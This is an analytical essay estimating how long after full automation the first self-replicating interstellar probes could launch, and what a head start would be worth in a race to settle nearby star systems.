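The best-known attempt to develop a launcher was Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. It planned to push gram-scale probes past the nearest star system at 0.2*c*. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) describes a launcher of 100 million small lasers with a total output of about 100 gigawatts. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, researchers combined the beams of tens of lasers in the laboratory, but most of the money never arrived and the project is now on hold. Laser power costs about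 $100 per watt, and one participant thought it would have to fall to between one and five cents per watt. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026) objects to calling Starshot a failure, because its first phase was never meant to build and launch a sail.

*Photonic Lightsails* (2025) explains that a sail's material has to absorb very little light over a range of wavelengths, because the laser light reaching the sail shifts toward red as the sail speeds up. In *The Hidden Physics Complicating Interstellar Lightsails*, Tomaswick (2026) describes a calculation that light itself also exerts a drag on fast sails. Williams (2026) reports in *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* that students at Cornell University have released free-flying light sails in orbit.

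Norder and colleagues tested a laboratory sail 200 nanometres thick and full of tiny holes, which made it lighter and more reflective. A 210-watt laser pushed it 1.75 micrometres in about 50 millionths of a second. The light was 3 percent as intense as Starshot's plan required. Within milliseconds, uneven heating began to bend the sail more than the light pushed it, and a temperature difference of about 8 °C was enough to make it buckle. The researchers expect the problem to be worse in a vacuum, where no air cools the sail.

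Fusion rockets need even more development. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, but it could fire only one or two pellets a day. Daedalus would have to fire 250 a second for four years, and each would have to release about ten thousand times as much energy as any laser-driven pellet has so far.

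## The delay between full automation and first launch

The wait for a first launch is easier to estimate if it is counted from full automation rather than from the first AI that can do all mental work, because robots will probably take longer than the AI. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a newly trained AI can run in millions of copies at once, while even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to manufacture by the millions. Data about physical work is also expensive to gather.

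Forecasts for the AI itself differ by decades. Binder says nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human researchers by about 2045, and perhaps much sooner.

### The energy for one probe

Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probe has about 5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy at 0.5*c*, which is most of the energy the world uses in a year. A launcher that wastes half its energy would need twice as much. An industry at Earth's heat limit of 10¹⁶ watts would produce that in a little over a day.

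A first launch is harder than this suggests, because the launcher has to deliver the energy before the probe moves out of range. A coilgun that accelerates the probe at 40,000 times Earth's gravity brings it to 0.5*c* in about seven minutes, so the coilgun needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ watts while it runs. Storing the energy beforehand would be hard. Today's batteries hold roughly a million joules per kilogram, so storing 10²¹ joules would take a trillion tonnes of them, about four times the mass of a launch-scale swarm made from thin iron film. A beam could deliver the energy more slowly, but at 10¹⁶ watts the probe would be more than twice as far away as Neptune by the time it reached full speed.

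The first launch therefore probably needs a swarm of collectors. A swarm supplying 2 × 10¹⁸ watts could run the coilgun, and it would be between five and six doublings smaller than the launch-scale swarm. Slower probes need less power. On the same track, a 500-tonne replicator with a fusion rocket would take about 40 minutes to reach 0.1*c* and need about 6 × 10¹⁷ watts.

### Twenty-two doublings

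Going from today's 2 × 10¹³ watts to the launch-scale swarm's 10²⁰ takes about 22 doublings. That is about 22 years if power doubles every year, or 45 years if it doubles every two years.

Davidson and Hadshar's learning estimates would make it much faster. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total is

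3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) years,

which approaches six years however many terms there are. Each group of doublings takes half as long as the one before, so all the later groups together can never take longer than the first one did. More generally, if the first doubling takes *T* years and the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings, the limit is 2*nT*. If the speed-up came gradually instead of in steps, the limit would be 4.3 years instead of six.

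The total time depends almost entirely on the early doublings. The first three take half of the six years, though industry grows only eightfold in that time. Under the formula, industry would later take less than two weeks to grow from a launch-scale swarm to one that captured all the Sun's light. That is not believable, so the calculation needs a floor on the doubling time. The table shows how long the 22 doublings take with different floors, starting from a doubling time of one year.

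| Doublings needed before the growth rate doubles | No floor | Floor of one month | Floor of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 22 years | 22 years | 22 years |
| 10 | 15.6 years | 15.6 years | 16.1 years |
| 5 | 9.5 years | 9.6 years | 13.6 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 6.5 years | 12.6 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 3.4 years | 11.6 years |

A one-month floor makes little difference unless learning is extremely fast. A six-month floor doubles the middle estimate of six years and makes the rate of learning matter much less.

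There is some evidence for both floors. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates how fast a solar power system designed for rapid growth could reproduce itself. Its panels last only a year, and some of them use materials that nobody yet produces at scale. The system first has to repay the energy that went into its own panels, cables and batteries. It also has to repay the energy that went into the factories, which is a bigger burden the faster the system grows. If it grows at a rate *g* per day, the average factory is only 1/*g* days old and has had little time to produce anything. The highest possible rate satisfies

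*g* × (*a* + *bg*) = 1,

where *a* is the number of days the system needs to repay its own energy and *b* measures the cost of the factories. For a system that stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 kilometres, *a* is 10.4 days and *b* is 154 days squared. This gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days, compared with seven if the factories cost nothing. Allowing for the time needed to build the factories raises it to 16 days. For the four designs that Binder considers, the doubling time is between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain adds twelve days of delay.

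But the rest of the economy has to double along with the power supply. With present methods and factories running around the clock, the whole economy could double in about seven months at the fastest. Free energy would reduce that only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Robots, vehicles and chips might limit it even more. A minimum doubling time of six months therefore seems reasonable if manufacturing improves slowly, while a minimum of one month would require better ways of making almost everything.

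The table also leaves out the slow start that Binder describes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, where electricity takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. Using those figures adds 4.6 years to every total except those in the bottom row, where it adds 5.1. The middle estimate rises from six years to nearly eleven.

### Starting again in space

After about nine doublings, industry has to start again in space from a seed that is tiny compared with the industry that sends it. Even these totals leave out that restart, because they are based on continuous growth from the same base to 10²⁰ watts.

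A 250,000-tonne seed would need about 2 × 10⁹ watts if it used as much power per tonne as Metzger and colleagues' lunar equipment. That is close to the output of the square kilometre of collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg start with on Mercury. From there, it takes about 30 doublings to reach the power needed for one fission probe and about 35 to reach a launch-scale swarm.

The time this adds depends on whether the speed gained on Earth carries over to space. Suppose industry on Earth completes its nine doublings in a little over five years, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings, and the seed then takes six months to reach its site. If industry in space doubles every month from the start, the launch-scale swarm is ready less than nine years after full automation. If learning has to start again from a doubling time of one year, and the doubling time can't fall below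 one month, the swarm is ready about 13 years after full automation. If the doubling time in space stays at one year, the swarm is ready after 41 years.

Designs and software would certainly carry over to space, but methods that rely on air, cooling water and nearby suppliers might not. Most of the estimate's range in years depends on whether those methods would work there, and there is almost no evidence either way because nobody has made a finished machine in space from local material.

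A seed a thousand times as heavy would save ten doublings, or ten months in the fastest case and ten years in the slowest. But landing 250 million tonnes on the Moon would take ten million Starship flights at 25 tonnes each, and Mercury is harder to reach. A seed could also leave before industry on Earth reached its heat limit, so that industry on Earth and in space grew at the same time. This would make sense if space industry grew slowly, because each year of waiting would then delay the first launch by a year.

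### What the swarm could send

Once the launch-scale swarm is finished, the number of launches depends mostly on the replicator's mass and the probe's speed. The table assumes a launcher that is 50% efficient and uses all the swarm's power.

| Probe | Time between launches | Launches in a year | Time to launch 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-gram replicator at 0.5*c*, fission rocket | 10 seconds | 3.2 million | 11 days |
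| 30-gram replicator at 0.8*c*, fusion rocket | 18 seconds | 1.75 million | 3 weeks |
| 500-tonne replicator at 0.1*c*, fusion rocket | 15 seconds | 2.1 million | 17 days |
| 500-tonne replicator at 0.2*c*, fusion rocket | 3.4 minutes | 155,000 | 8 months |
| 500-tonne replicator at 0.5*c*, fusion rocket | 26 hours | 340 | 300 years |
| 500-tonne replicator at 0.8*c*, fusion rocket | 9 years | About 0.1 | 870,000 years |

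The swarm could therefore launch a probe toward each of 100,000 stars within a month if the probes were light and fast or heavy and slow, but not if they were heavy and fast. An actor whose replicator turned out to weigh 500 tonnes would have to accept a lower speed or wait for a much larger swarm.

These rates are based only on energy. At 40,000 times Earth's gravity, a probe needs 17 minutes to reach 0.8*c*, so about 57 probes would have to be on the coilgun's track at once, and the track would be about as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The probes launched each year would weigh 26 million tonnes, less than the cars the world now makes in three months, but nearly all of that weight is fusion fuel. In Freitas's design, the fuel contains helium-3 from a giant planet, and each balloon factory collects roughly 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year. Supplying the launcher this way would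 take about 26,000 factories. The first probe would need only 15 tonnes, which one factory could collect in less than a week.

### Steps that faster growth does not shorten

Doubling the number of factories halves the time it takes to make a million probes but does not shorten a test that takes ten years.

Travel is the simplest cause of delay. On the direct path that uses the least fuel, a spacecraft reaches Mercury in about three and a half months, but it arrives so fast that it still needs a lot of fuel to stop. BepiColombo instead used planetary flybys to slow down, on a seven-year route. NASA's Juno took five years to reach Jupiter. With plenty of fuel, spacecraft could go faster, but engineers would still lose months whenever something broke at Mercury and the replacement had to come from Earth. Ten such repairs, one after another, would take several years.

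Better design could prevent some of those failures, and AI should be very good at design. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They acknowledge that some experiments have to happen one after another and that others, such as human drug trials, are hard to speed up. But they argue that simulations can replace many experiments, that millions of years' worth of thought could go into planning the rest, and that a few slow fields don't reduce overall progress much because it is an average across fields.

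The last of these answers doesn't help with a probe. A world with excellent computers and mediocre rockets has made a lot of progress on average, but it still can't stop a spacecraft at another star. The launcher, shield, brakes, chips and replicator all have to work, so the launch date depends on whichever takes longest to develop. Simulations should help with dust impacts, where the physics is fairly well known, but less with predicting whether a furnace lining will crack after the thirtieth batch of ore.

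A flight test of a rocket that brakes within weeks could take only a few months, although the last signals from a probe that had cruised at 0.8*c* for a month would take over three weeks to come back. A full test of a magnetic sail that needs a decade or more to slow down would take that long. An actor in a hurry might choose a worse brake because it could confirm sooner that the brake worked.

The replicator is harder to test. Engineers often heat parts to make them age faster, which works well when heat speeds up the process that would cause the failure. But there is no accepted way to speed up the growth of the tiny metal whiskers that worry Marinko, for example.

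A full rehearsal would put a replicator on an asteroid, cut off all help, and wait for it to build an industry. A 500-tonne replicator would need 21 doublings to reach a billion tonnes, which would take 21 months at one doubling a month or 21 years at one a year. A 30-gram replicator would need 45 doublings. If 29 rehearsals all succeeded, engineers could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below one in ten. They could run all 29 at the same time, but each would still take as long.

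Growing the swarm would itself provide some of this experience, because it also requires factories to copy themselves many times. But that industry could get chips and advice from Earth, which a replicator at another star can't, so success at Mercury wouldn't prove that the probe would work.

None of these tests has to come before the first departure. When a launch takes ten seconds of the swarm's power, an actor could send several untested designs and send better ones later. It could also keep improving the software after launch, although updates could not fix hardware faults such as a bearing made from the wrong steel. A probe travelling at 0.5*c* takes 8.4 years to reach the nearest star, and radio instructions take 4.2, so updates sent within about four years of launch would arrive before the probe. At 0.8*c*, that window would be only about one year.

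### From nine years to sixty

The table combines these steps for the 35-tonne fission probe and a seed of 250,000 tonnes. All the figures are in years.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth on Earth before the seed leaves | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Travel to Mercury and setting up | 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| About 30 doublings in space | 2.5 | 15 | 30 |
| Tests before launch | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| **From full automation to first launch** | **9** | **26** | **59** |

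In the fast case, industry on Earth speeds up after every three doublings, and industry in space doubles every month. The middle case uses Binder's slow start, with two doublings on Earth before the seed leaves, and industry in space doubles every six months. The slow case adds five years for companies to learn to run factories without people and uses BepiColombo's travel time, and industry in space doubles every year. The swarm keeps growing during the tests, so in the fast case it reaches launch scale about six months before the first launch. In the middle case it reaches launch scale at about the time of the first launch, and in the slow case it does so four or five years before the first launch.

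If full automation came in 2035, the first launch would take place in 2044, 2061 or 2094, depending on the case. The doubling time in space accounts for more than half of the difference between the fast and slow cases. The testing times are guesses, but the slow case would take almost 50 years even without tests.

These cases don't cover every possibility. With a doubling time of two years, the growth in space alone would take 60 years. Molecular machines could make everything faster than in the fast case, at least until heat became a problem. All three cases also assume that a probe is possible, which requires a replicator that can make its own chips.

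### Why published forecasts disagree

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses self-replicating interstellar probes as an example of a technology whose development time almost nobody has tried to estimate. It argues that people who expect a short wait have thought hard about how capable AI will become but much less about how difficult particular machines are to build. It proposes choosing a technology, specifying what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of this approach, Binder's work on solar power.

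Its example of a short forecast comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. Her forecast is about invention and starts from superhuman AI instead of full automation. A tiny craft that flew past another star at 0.2*c* might be possible that soon, since Breakthrough Starshot's design needed only about 100 gigawatts. Launching the 35-tonne probe within two years would require power to grow about a hundred-thousandfold, which means doubling every six weeks from the first day.

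Epoch AI also gives two cases in which people worked out a technology correctly long before it existed. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI cites these cases as evidence that such calculations can be useful, but admits that it picked successes. They also show how long it can take to build the hardware for a sound idea, although much of the delay was due to how few people were working on the problem, a cause that AI would remove.

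Jordan Stone's dates are later than Cotra's because they include construction. Stone thinks that work on a Dyson swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AI becomes transformative, and that a full swarm would take another 20 to 60 years. A launch-scale swarm needs only 35 of the 55 doublings. If the doubling time stayed constant, it would be ready 13 to 38 years after construction began, or between about 2048 and 2098. These dates agree fairly well with the middle and slow cases, but they aren't independent support, since Stone's range also comes from a modified version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model.

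Armstrong and Sandberg allow a few millennia for the necessary machines to appear. Epoch AI describes them as arguing that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe "within decades", but that is how long the project takes once the machines exist. If they are right that the technology is 2,000 years away at the ordinary pace, the tenfold speed-up in research that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would still leave a wait of 200 years. If it is only a century away, the wait is ten years. This difference is the strongest reason to estimate how hard the probe is to develop, as well as how fast factories can grow.

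In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander contrasts "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033" with the slower future that AI 2040 recommends. The phrase vividly describes an uncontrolled race and isn't a worked-out forecast. It assumes that superintelligence arrives around 2030 and that very small machines can do within three years what takes nine years in the fast case.

Even in the slower future, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If energy use also doubled every year from 2033, it would have grown about 130-fold by 2040, when superintelligence arrives in the scenario. The remaining 15 of the 22 doublings would take another 15 years at the same rate, not counting the restart in space. Alexander gives no date for the first probes, and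 says that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, they should have that time.

World energy use has grown only about tenfold in the past century, which is one doubling every 30 years. At that rate, 22 doublings would take more than 650 years. Sceptics can reasonably forecast from this rate if people remain necessary for building and running power plants, but it is little guide to growth under full automation. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether and when full automation will happen.

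A delay could also be deliberate. Forethought suggests holding back the first probes until people have had time to choose the rules that each probe's AI guardian will enforce. It adds that it may be better to wait until technology is nearly mature, because only then would anyone know which dangers the guardians had to prevent. Faster factories wouldn't shorten the time needed to choose the rules. They might shorten the wait for mature technology, but an actor who could launch in nine years would still have to choose to wait longer and trust everyone else to do the same.

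## What a head start is worth

A probe that leaves first may not arrive first. The first launch would use the earliest design that works, and a rival that launches five years later may have a lighter replicator, a better rocket or a shield that lets its probe fly faster. Whether the first probe stays ahead depends mostly on how far it has to go.

### When a later probe arrives first

Suppose one probe leaves for a star *L* light-years away at speed *v*₁, and a second leaves *d* years later at a higher speed *v*₂. With speeds as fractions of *c*, the first arrives after *L*/*v*₁ years and the second after *d* + *L*/*v*₂. The later probe therefore wins if

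*L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*.

Sandberg uses this rule to work out how long an actor can afford to wait for a faster probe. Turned round, it gives the distance out to which a head start holds:

*L* = *d* / (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂).

A probe travelling at 0.5*c* takes 2 years to cover a light-year, while a rival at 0.8*c* takes 1.25 years. If the slower probe leaves five years earlier, its lead shrinks by nine months per light-year and is gone after 6.7 light-years. It would reach Barnard's Star, 6 light-years away, six months before the rival, but would reach Wolf 359, 7.9 light-years away, eleven months after it.

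Only three systems lie within 6.7 light-years: Alpha Centauri, Barnard's Star and Luhman 16, a pair of brown dwarfs, which are too light to shine like stars. If the first probe flies at 0.8*c* and the rival's at 0.9*c*, the same five-year head start lets the first probe arrive first at any system within 36 light-years. *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (Reylé, Jardine and colleagues, 2023) lists 336 systems within 32.6 light-years. At the same density, there would be about 450 within 36 light-years.

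| First probe against rival | 1-year lead | 5-year lead | 20-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* against 0.2*c* | 0.2 light-years, no systems | 1 light-year, no systems | 4 light-years, no systems |
| 0.5*c* against 0.8*c* | 1.3 light-years, no systems | 6.7 light-years, 3 systems | 27 light-years, about 180 |
| 0.8*c* against 0.9*c* | 7 light-years, 3 systems | 36 light-years, about 450 | 144 light-years, about 29,000 |
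| 0.9*c* against 0.99*c* | 10 light-years, 9 systems | 50 light-years, about 1,200 | 198 light-years, about 75,000 |

The larger counts are based on the assumption that systems are as common farther out as near the Sun. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, doubling the lead multiplies the number of systems within that distance by eight.

An actor whose replicator weighs 500 tonnes and has to travel slowly would need a 21-year lead to reach even the nearest star before a rival only twice as fast (top row).

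The speeds in the rule are averages for the whole trip, including the time spent slowing down. A 500-tonne replicator that cruises at 0.5*c* takes around 20 years to reach the nearest star if it stops with a magnetic sail, and 8.4 years if it stops with a fusion rocket. The rocket-braked replicator could leave more than eleven years later and still arrive first, although it would weigh about a hundred times as much at launch.

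### How long to wait

Andrew Kennedy turned the same trade-off into a question about timing. If ships keep getting faster, travellers who leave today may find later travellers already living at the destination, so each generation has a reason to stay at home. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap and showed that it has a way out. Let speed grow exponentially from *v*₀ at a rate *g*. Someone who waits *t* years and then leaves arrives after

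*T* = *t* + *L* / (*v*₀e^(*gt*))

years. Waiting shortens the trip a lot at first and less and less later on. *T* is smallest when the trip itself takes 1/*g* years. If speed grows by 5 percent a year, for instance, the time to leave is when the trip has come down to about 20 years. Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, draws the consequence for a race: a ship that leaves at the minimum beats every ship that leaves before or after it.

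Kennedy's example is a trip of 6 light-years with growth of 1.4 percent a year. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the result as a departure in about 635 years and a journey of 145 years. The formula above gives only 72 years of travel if speed grows by 1.4 percent a year. The 145-year figure fits if energy grows at that rate instead, since at low speeds doubling a ship's speed takes four times the energy.

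*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls the pessimistic version the incessant obsolescence postulate, which holds that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will overtake it. According to the same paper, the postulate eventually stops holding. One reason is the speed of light, *c*. Heller points out in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) that speed can't keep doubling as it approaches *c*. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), Heller's paper derives a speed beyond which waiting for a faster probe no longer brings an earlier arrival.

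An industrial explosion brings that point much closer. Suppose the energy available for each kilogram of probe doubles every year. By Kennedy's formula, the best time to launch would then be when the trip takes 2.9 years, but reaching the nearest star in that time would require flying faster than light. With the relativistic formula for kinetic energy, waiting no longer leads to an earlier arrival once probes can travel at about 0.76*c* for the nearest star, or about 0.992*c* for a star 100 light-years away.

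An actor may be waiting for better engineering, though, rather than more energy. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, a probe carrying a 30-gram replicator needs a mass of about 1,150 tonnes to stop from 0.9*c*, compared with about 14 tonnes from 0.8*c*. A launch-scale swarm could still launch the heavier probe with 45 minutes of its output, and could send one to each of the 450 nearest systems in two weeks. It would be harder to build an engine and a shield that work at 0.9*c*, and progress on them has no doubling time.

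The wait calculation also assumes a choice between leaving now and leaving later, which makes sense for a ship full of people. But when a launch takes 18 seconds of a swarm's power, the leader can launch now and again later, with faster probes that overtake the first ones. A rival that can launch at 0.9*c* five years after the leader's first launch gets to distant systems first only if the leader is still launching probes at 0.8*c*. The lead that matters for distant stars is therefore the gap between the dates on which each side can launch its fastest useful probe. The date of the first launch matters only for nearby stars.

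### More power, secrecy and a common top speed

If two groups start at the same time with the same technology, Sandberg finds that the one with more resources wins by copying the other's list of targets, sending probes of the same mass, and spending its extra energy on making them faster.

The poorer group could try sending fewer, faster probes. Suppose it has a tenth of a launch-scale swarm and its rival has a whole one. In a month it can send 98 probes at 0.9*c*, while the unsuspecting rival sends 146,000 at 0.8*c*. The poorer group then reaches its 98 systems first. But if the rival notices the plan, it can send 98 equally fast probes to the same systems using only three days of its swarm's output, and a backup for each using another three. Sandberg concludes that hidden information and randomised choices of target would be important in such a race.

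While industry is still doubling, a head start is also an advantage in resources. If industry doubles every *T* years, a lead of *d* years makes the leader 2^(*d*/*T*) times as powerful as the other side. A one-year lead is a factor of 2 if industry doubles every year, 4 if it doubles every six months, and about 4,000 if it doubles every month. The factor shrinks once the leader runs short of material or sunlight and the other side catches up.

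A richer group that expects its technology to improve has little reason to hurry, since launching too early only gives it slow probes. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might therefore all wait until the technology is mature, and then the richer one wins. The poorer group can foresee this, so its best chance is to launch early and in secret, if secrecy is possible, and hope that the others notice too late.

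If, however, dust, heat and braking set a top speed that both sides can reach, extra energy allows more probes but not faster ones. A probe that leaves five years later arrives five years later, whether the star is 4 light-years away or 4,000. Even a lead of a few weeks would then hold at any distance, provided the probes arrive.

Some of the leader's probes will fail, and Sandberg expects a race at the speed limit to become a gamble on the other side's failures. If the leader sends one probe to each of 450 systems and a fifth are lost, 90 systems are open to whoever comes next. Sending three probes to each system would cut that to about four, assuming independent losses, so a leader with power to spare can secure most of those 90. A fatal design fault shared by every probe would still leave all 450 open. Sandberg adds that competitors might deliberately fly at speeds where most probes fail,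 treating each one as a lottery ticket.

The farther probes travel, the closer two speeds must be to count as equal. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year for a speed increase of one part in a billion. Over 36 light-years, the same increase would save about a second.

### Stopping on the way to go faster

A weaker group has another option, which Sandberg calls the near-far strategy. The group first sends probes to nearby stars, uses what they find there to build a more powerful launcher, and then sends fast probes to the distant target.

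In Sandberg's example, group 1 has 80 percent of the solar system's resources and heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83*c*, arriving after 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 0.55*c* and would need 361 years. If it first spreads out at that speed and collects resources, it can launch again close to the speed of light and arrive after 214 years, 26 years ahead of group 1. Less than 7 years of collecting doesn't give it enough extra speed, and more than 40 gives group 1 too great a lead. By Sandberg's formula, the best time to launch again is after about 12 years.

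The model spreads resources evenly through space, at 0.004 solar systems' worth per cubic light-year. In 12 years at 0.55*c*, group 2 would cover a sphere about 7 light-years in radius, which in the model contains between five and six solar systems' worth. That sphere actually contains the same three systems as before, with a combined mass a little over twice the Sun's, and the probes would reach the third only just before the dash.

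More seriously, the example allows no time for building anything. Sandberg acknowledges that a long building time could defeat the strategy, and cites an estimate of about 40 years from the earlier paper with Armstrong. Adding 40 years to group 2's 214 gives 254, so group 2 would lose the race it wins in the example. The stop would save time only for destinations beyond roughly 280 light-years.

The building time depends on how fast a replicator can grow on its own. A 500-tonne replicator needs about 44 doublings to reach a launch-scale swarm. At one doubling a year, that would take 44 years, which is close to Sandberg's figure. It would take 22 years at one doubling every six months and less than four years at one a month. At the monthly rate, group 2 would win its race comfortably.

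Group 1 also plays badly in this example, as Sandberg points out. It is richer and faster, so it could have claimed the nearby stars first and launched from there itself. The strategy favors whoever can reach the nearest systems and build there quickly, and even a short head start holds best at those systems.

### Whether the first to arrive can stay

Sandberg's race relies on the scorched-earth threat, which would leave an invader with nothing if carried out. But the trip takes very little energy compared with what the invader could win. Launching one of the light fusion probes at 0.8*c* takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, which a star like the Sun gives off in five millionths of a second. An invader could fail a billion times and still gain more than it spent if it won once, so the threat has to be almost perfectly reliable.

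It also requires a defender that can turn matter into energy on a huge scale. That is reasonable for Sandberg, who assumes fully mature technology, but a replicator that landed last year with a few tonnes of furnaces couldn't destroy an asteroid belt.

Jordan Stone gives other reasons to expect defence to win, but they apply only once the defender has a collector swarm. A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest, so collectors could move out of the way. The defender can repair damage with nearby material, while the attacker has to send everything across light-years. An attacker 100 light-years away also sees the target as it was a century ago and has to wait a century after its strike lands to learn whether it worked. It would therefore have to send far more than seemed necessary. If the attacker wants the system, destroying the swarm isn't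 enough, because defenders waiting outside the system could return and rebuild from the wreckage.

Stone puts the balance at about 1 to 5, and thinks 1 to 20 is plausible. At 1 to 5, a defender can hold off a swarm five times as large as its own. Stone bases this estimate on judgement rather than a model.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion about wars between galaxies. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge argues that invasion ships are at a disadvantage because they have to carry fuel to brake. Rob Wiblin, who presents the analysis in a video for 80,000 Hours, adds that braking makes them easy to see. Missiles don't need to brake, but one fired from 2.5 million light-years away at 0.9*c* gives the defender up to 250,000 years of warning. Lasers give no warning, but they can't follow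 a target that moves after they fire. According to an anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, the essay's optics contain an error of ten orders of magnitude, but its conclusion may still hold.

Much of this advantage comes from distance, but the first interstellar settlements would be close to home. A missile fired from 10 light-years away arrives 13 months after the light from its launch if it travels at 0.9*c*, and 37 days after at 0.99*c*. Lasers are also more practical at this range. A mirror a few hundred kilometres across could focus light on a spot about 1,000 kilometres wide. If a launch-scale swarm put 1 percent of its output into the beam, the spot would be more than 900 times as bright as sunlight at Earth, enough to melt steel.

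The attacker would still have to find a target it could both hit and damage. Its picture of the target would be ten years old, and the beam would take another ten years to arrive. A factory ship that changed its speed by one metre a second at the start of those twenty years would end up about 600,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. A factory dug into an asteroid would have a predictable orbit, but the rock above would help protect it. Its solar collectors would be the weak point, since they have to sit in the open.

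So a young settlement is in danger until it has spread out and built up some power. In Stone's account, this stage lasts about 20 years, until the settlement has a primitive swarm. Stone thinks the next arrival would probably come only a few years after the first, too soon for the first mover to have set up sophisticated defences, and that fights between spacecraft favour the attacker.

A rough calculation supports that figure. At 1 to 5, a settlement facing a launch-scale swarm needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ watts. A 500-tonne replicator reaches that power after 42 doublings, which takes 21 years if it doubles every six months and three and a half years if it doubles monthly.

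If the settlement needs *B* years to become safe, the head start has to cover those years as well, and the distance out to which it holds falls to

*L* = (*d* − *B*) / (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂).

Without any build-up time, a five-year lead at 0.8*c* against missiles at 0.9*c* secures about 450 systems within 36 light-years. A build-up of three and a half years reduces that to about 12 systems within 11 light-years, and lasers would reduce the distance further, to 6 light-years. With a build-up of 21 years, a five-year lead secures no systems.

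This is the worst case, in which the rival is willing to bombard settlements from home, with weapons it could also turn on the leader's own swarm. A rival that only sends its own replicators is much less dangerous. If the second replicator arrives *d* years after the first, the first industry has already doubled *d*/*T* times, where *T* is the doubling time in years. If industry doubles every six months, a five-year gap makes the first industry about a thousand times as large as the second. If it doubles every year and the gap is one year, the first is only twice as large, and Stone's close fight becomes likely.

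Two replicators might land on different asteroids and grow until they met, without fighting. With both growing at the same rate, the one that started a year earlier would get two-thirds of the system if they doubled every year, 80 percent if they doubled every six months, and practically all of it if they doubled every month. Fast replication therefore strengthens the earlier claim even if nobody defends it.

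Everyone has more reason to race when the first to reach a star system is more likely to keep it. To counter this, Forethought proposes that the AI guardian in each system block probes from leaving if they broke agreed rules against racing. The rules would also have to cover the first launches from our solar system, since those determine who holds the nearest stars.

### Going where nobody can follow

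A group could also avoid defending its claim by settling where no rival can ever arrive. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider what happens when powerful groups pursue weaker ones through space. They think the most likely choices are to flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand in every direction and claim as much as possible.

Fleeing to a nearby star only postpones a probe's encounter with its pursuer. A pursuer with the same top speed never catches the probe in transit, but the probe has to stop somewhere to build. If it left five years ahead, it has five years at its destination before the pursuer arrives.

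Over billions of light-years, the expansion of the universe can let an earlier probe escape a later one permanently. Because the expansion is speeding up, even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Sandberg puts this limit at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years, measured by the galaxies' current distances. A probe launched once at 0.5*c* gets only about 4 billion light-years. The limit for near-light-speed probes shrinks by roughly one light-year for every year of delay. If two groups can both travel at almost the speed of light and one leaves five years earlier, it can reach a shell about five light-years thick that the other can never reach.

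At the usual density of large galaxies, such a shell would contain about four of the roughly four billion inside the limit. If the rival started fifty years behind the leader instead of five, the shell would still contain only about forty. The rival could cancel the five-year delay by travelling only about three parts in ten billion faster. Sandberg notes that a slower group can also escape if it starts early enough or far enough out.

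By the same arithmetic, a civilisation with no rivals would lose access to about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies for each year it delayed. If it waited a century, it would lose about one galaxy in fifty million.

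## What launch preparations would look like from outside

Secrecy would help a weaker group most, as Sandberg argued, but nearly every step of the work gives off light or heat. The table lists the signs in roughly the order they would appear.

| Sign | What could detect it | From how far | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launches | Missile-warning satellites, radar, onlookers | Anywhere on Earth and in low orbit | Satellites, data centres, a Moon base |
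| Mining and refining | Infrared telescopes, visiting spacecraft | The asteroid belt, once a factory gives off about 65 megawatts | Metals, rocket fuel |
| First collectors | Asteroid surveys, cameras that watch the Sun's surroundings | Most of the inner solar system, but poorly near the Sun | Power for mining or computing |
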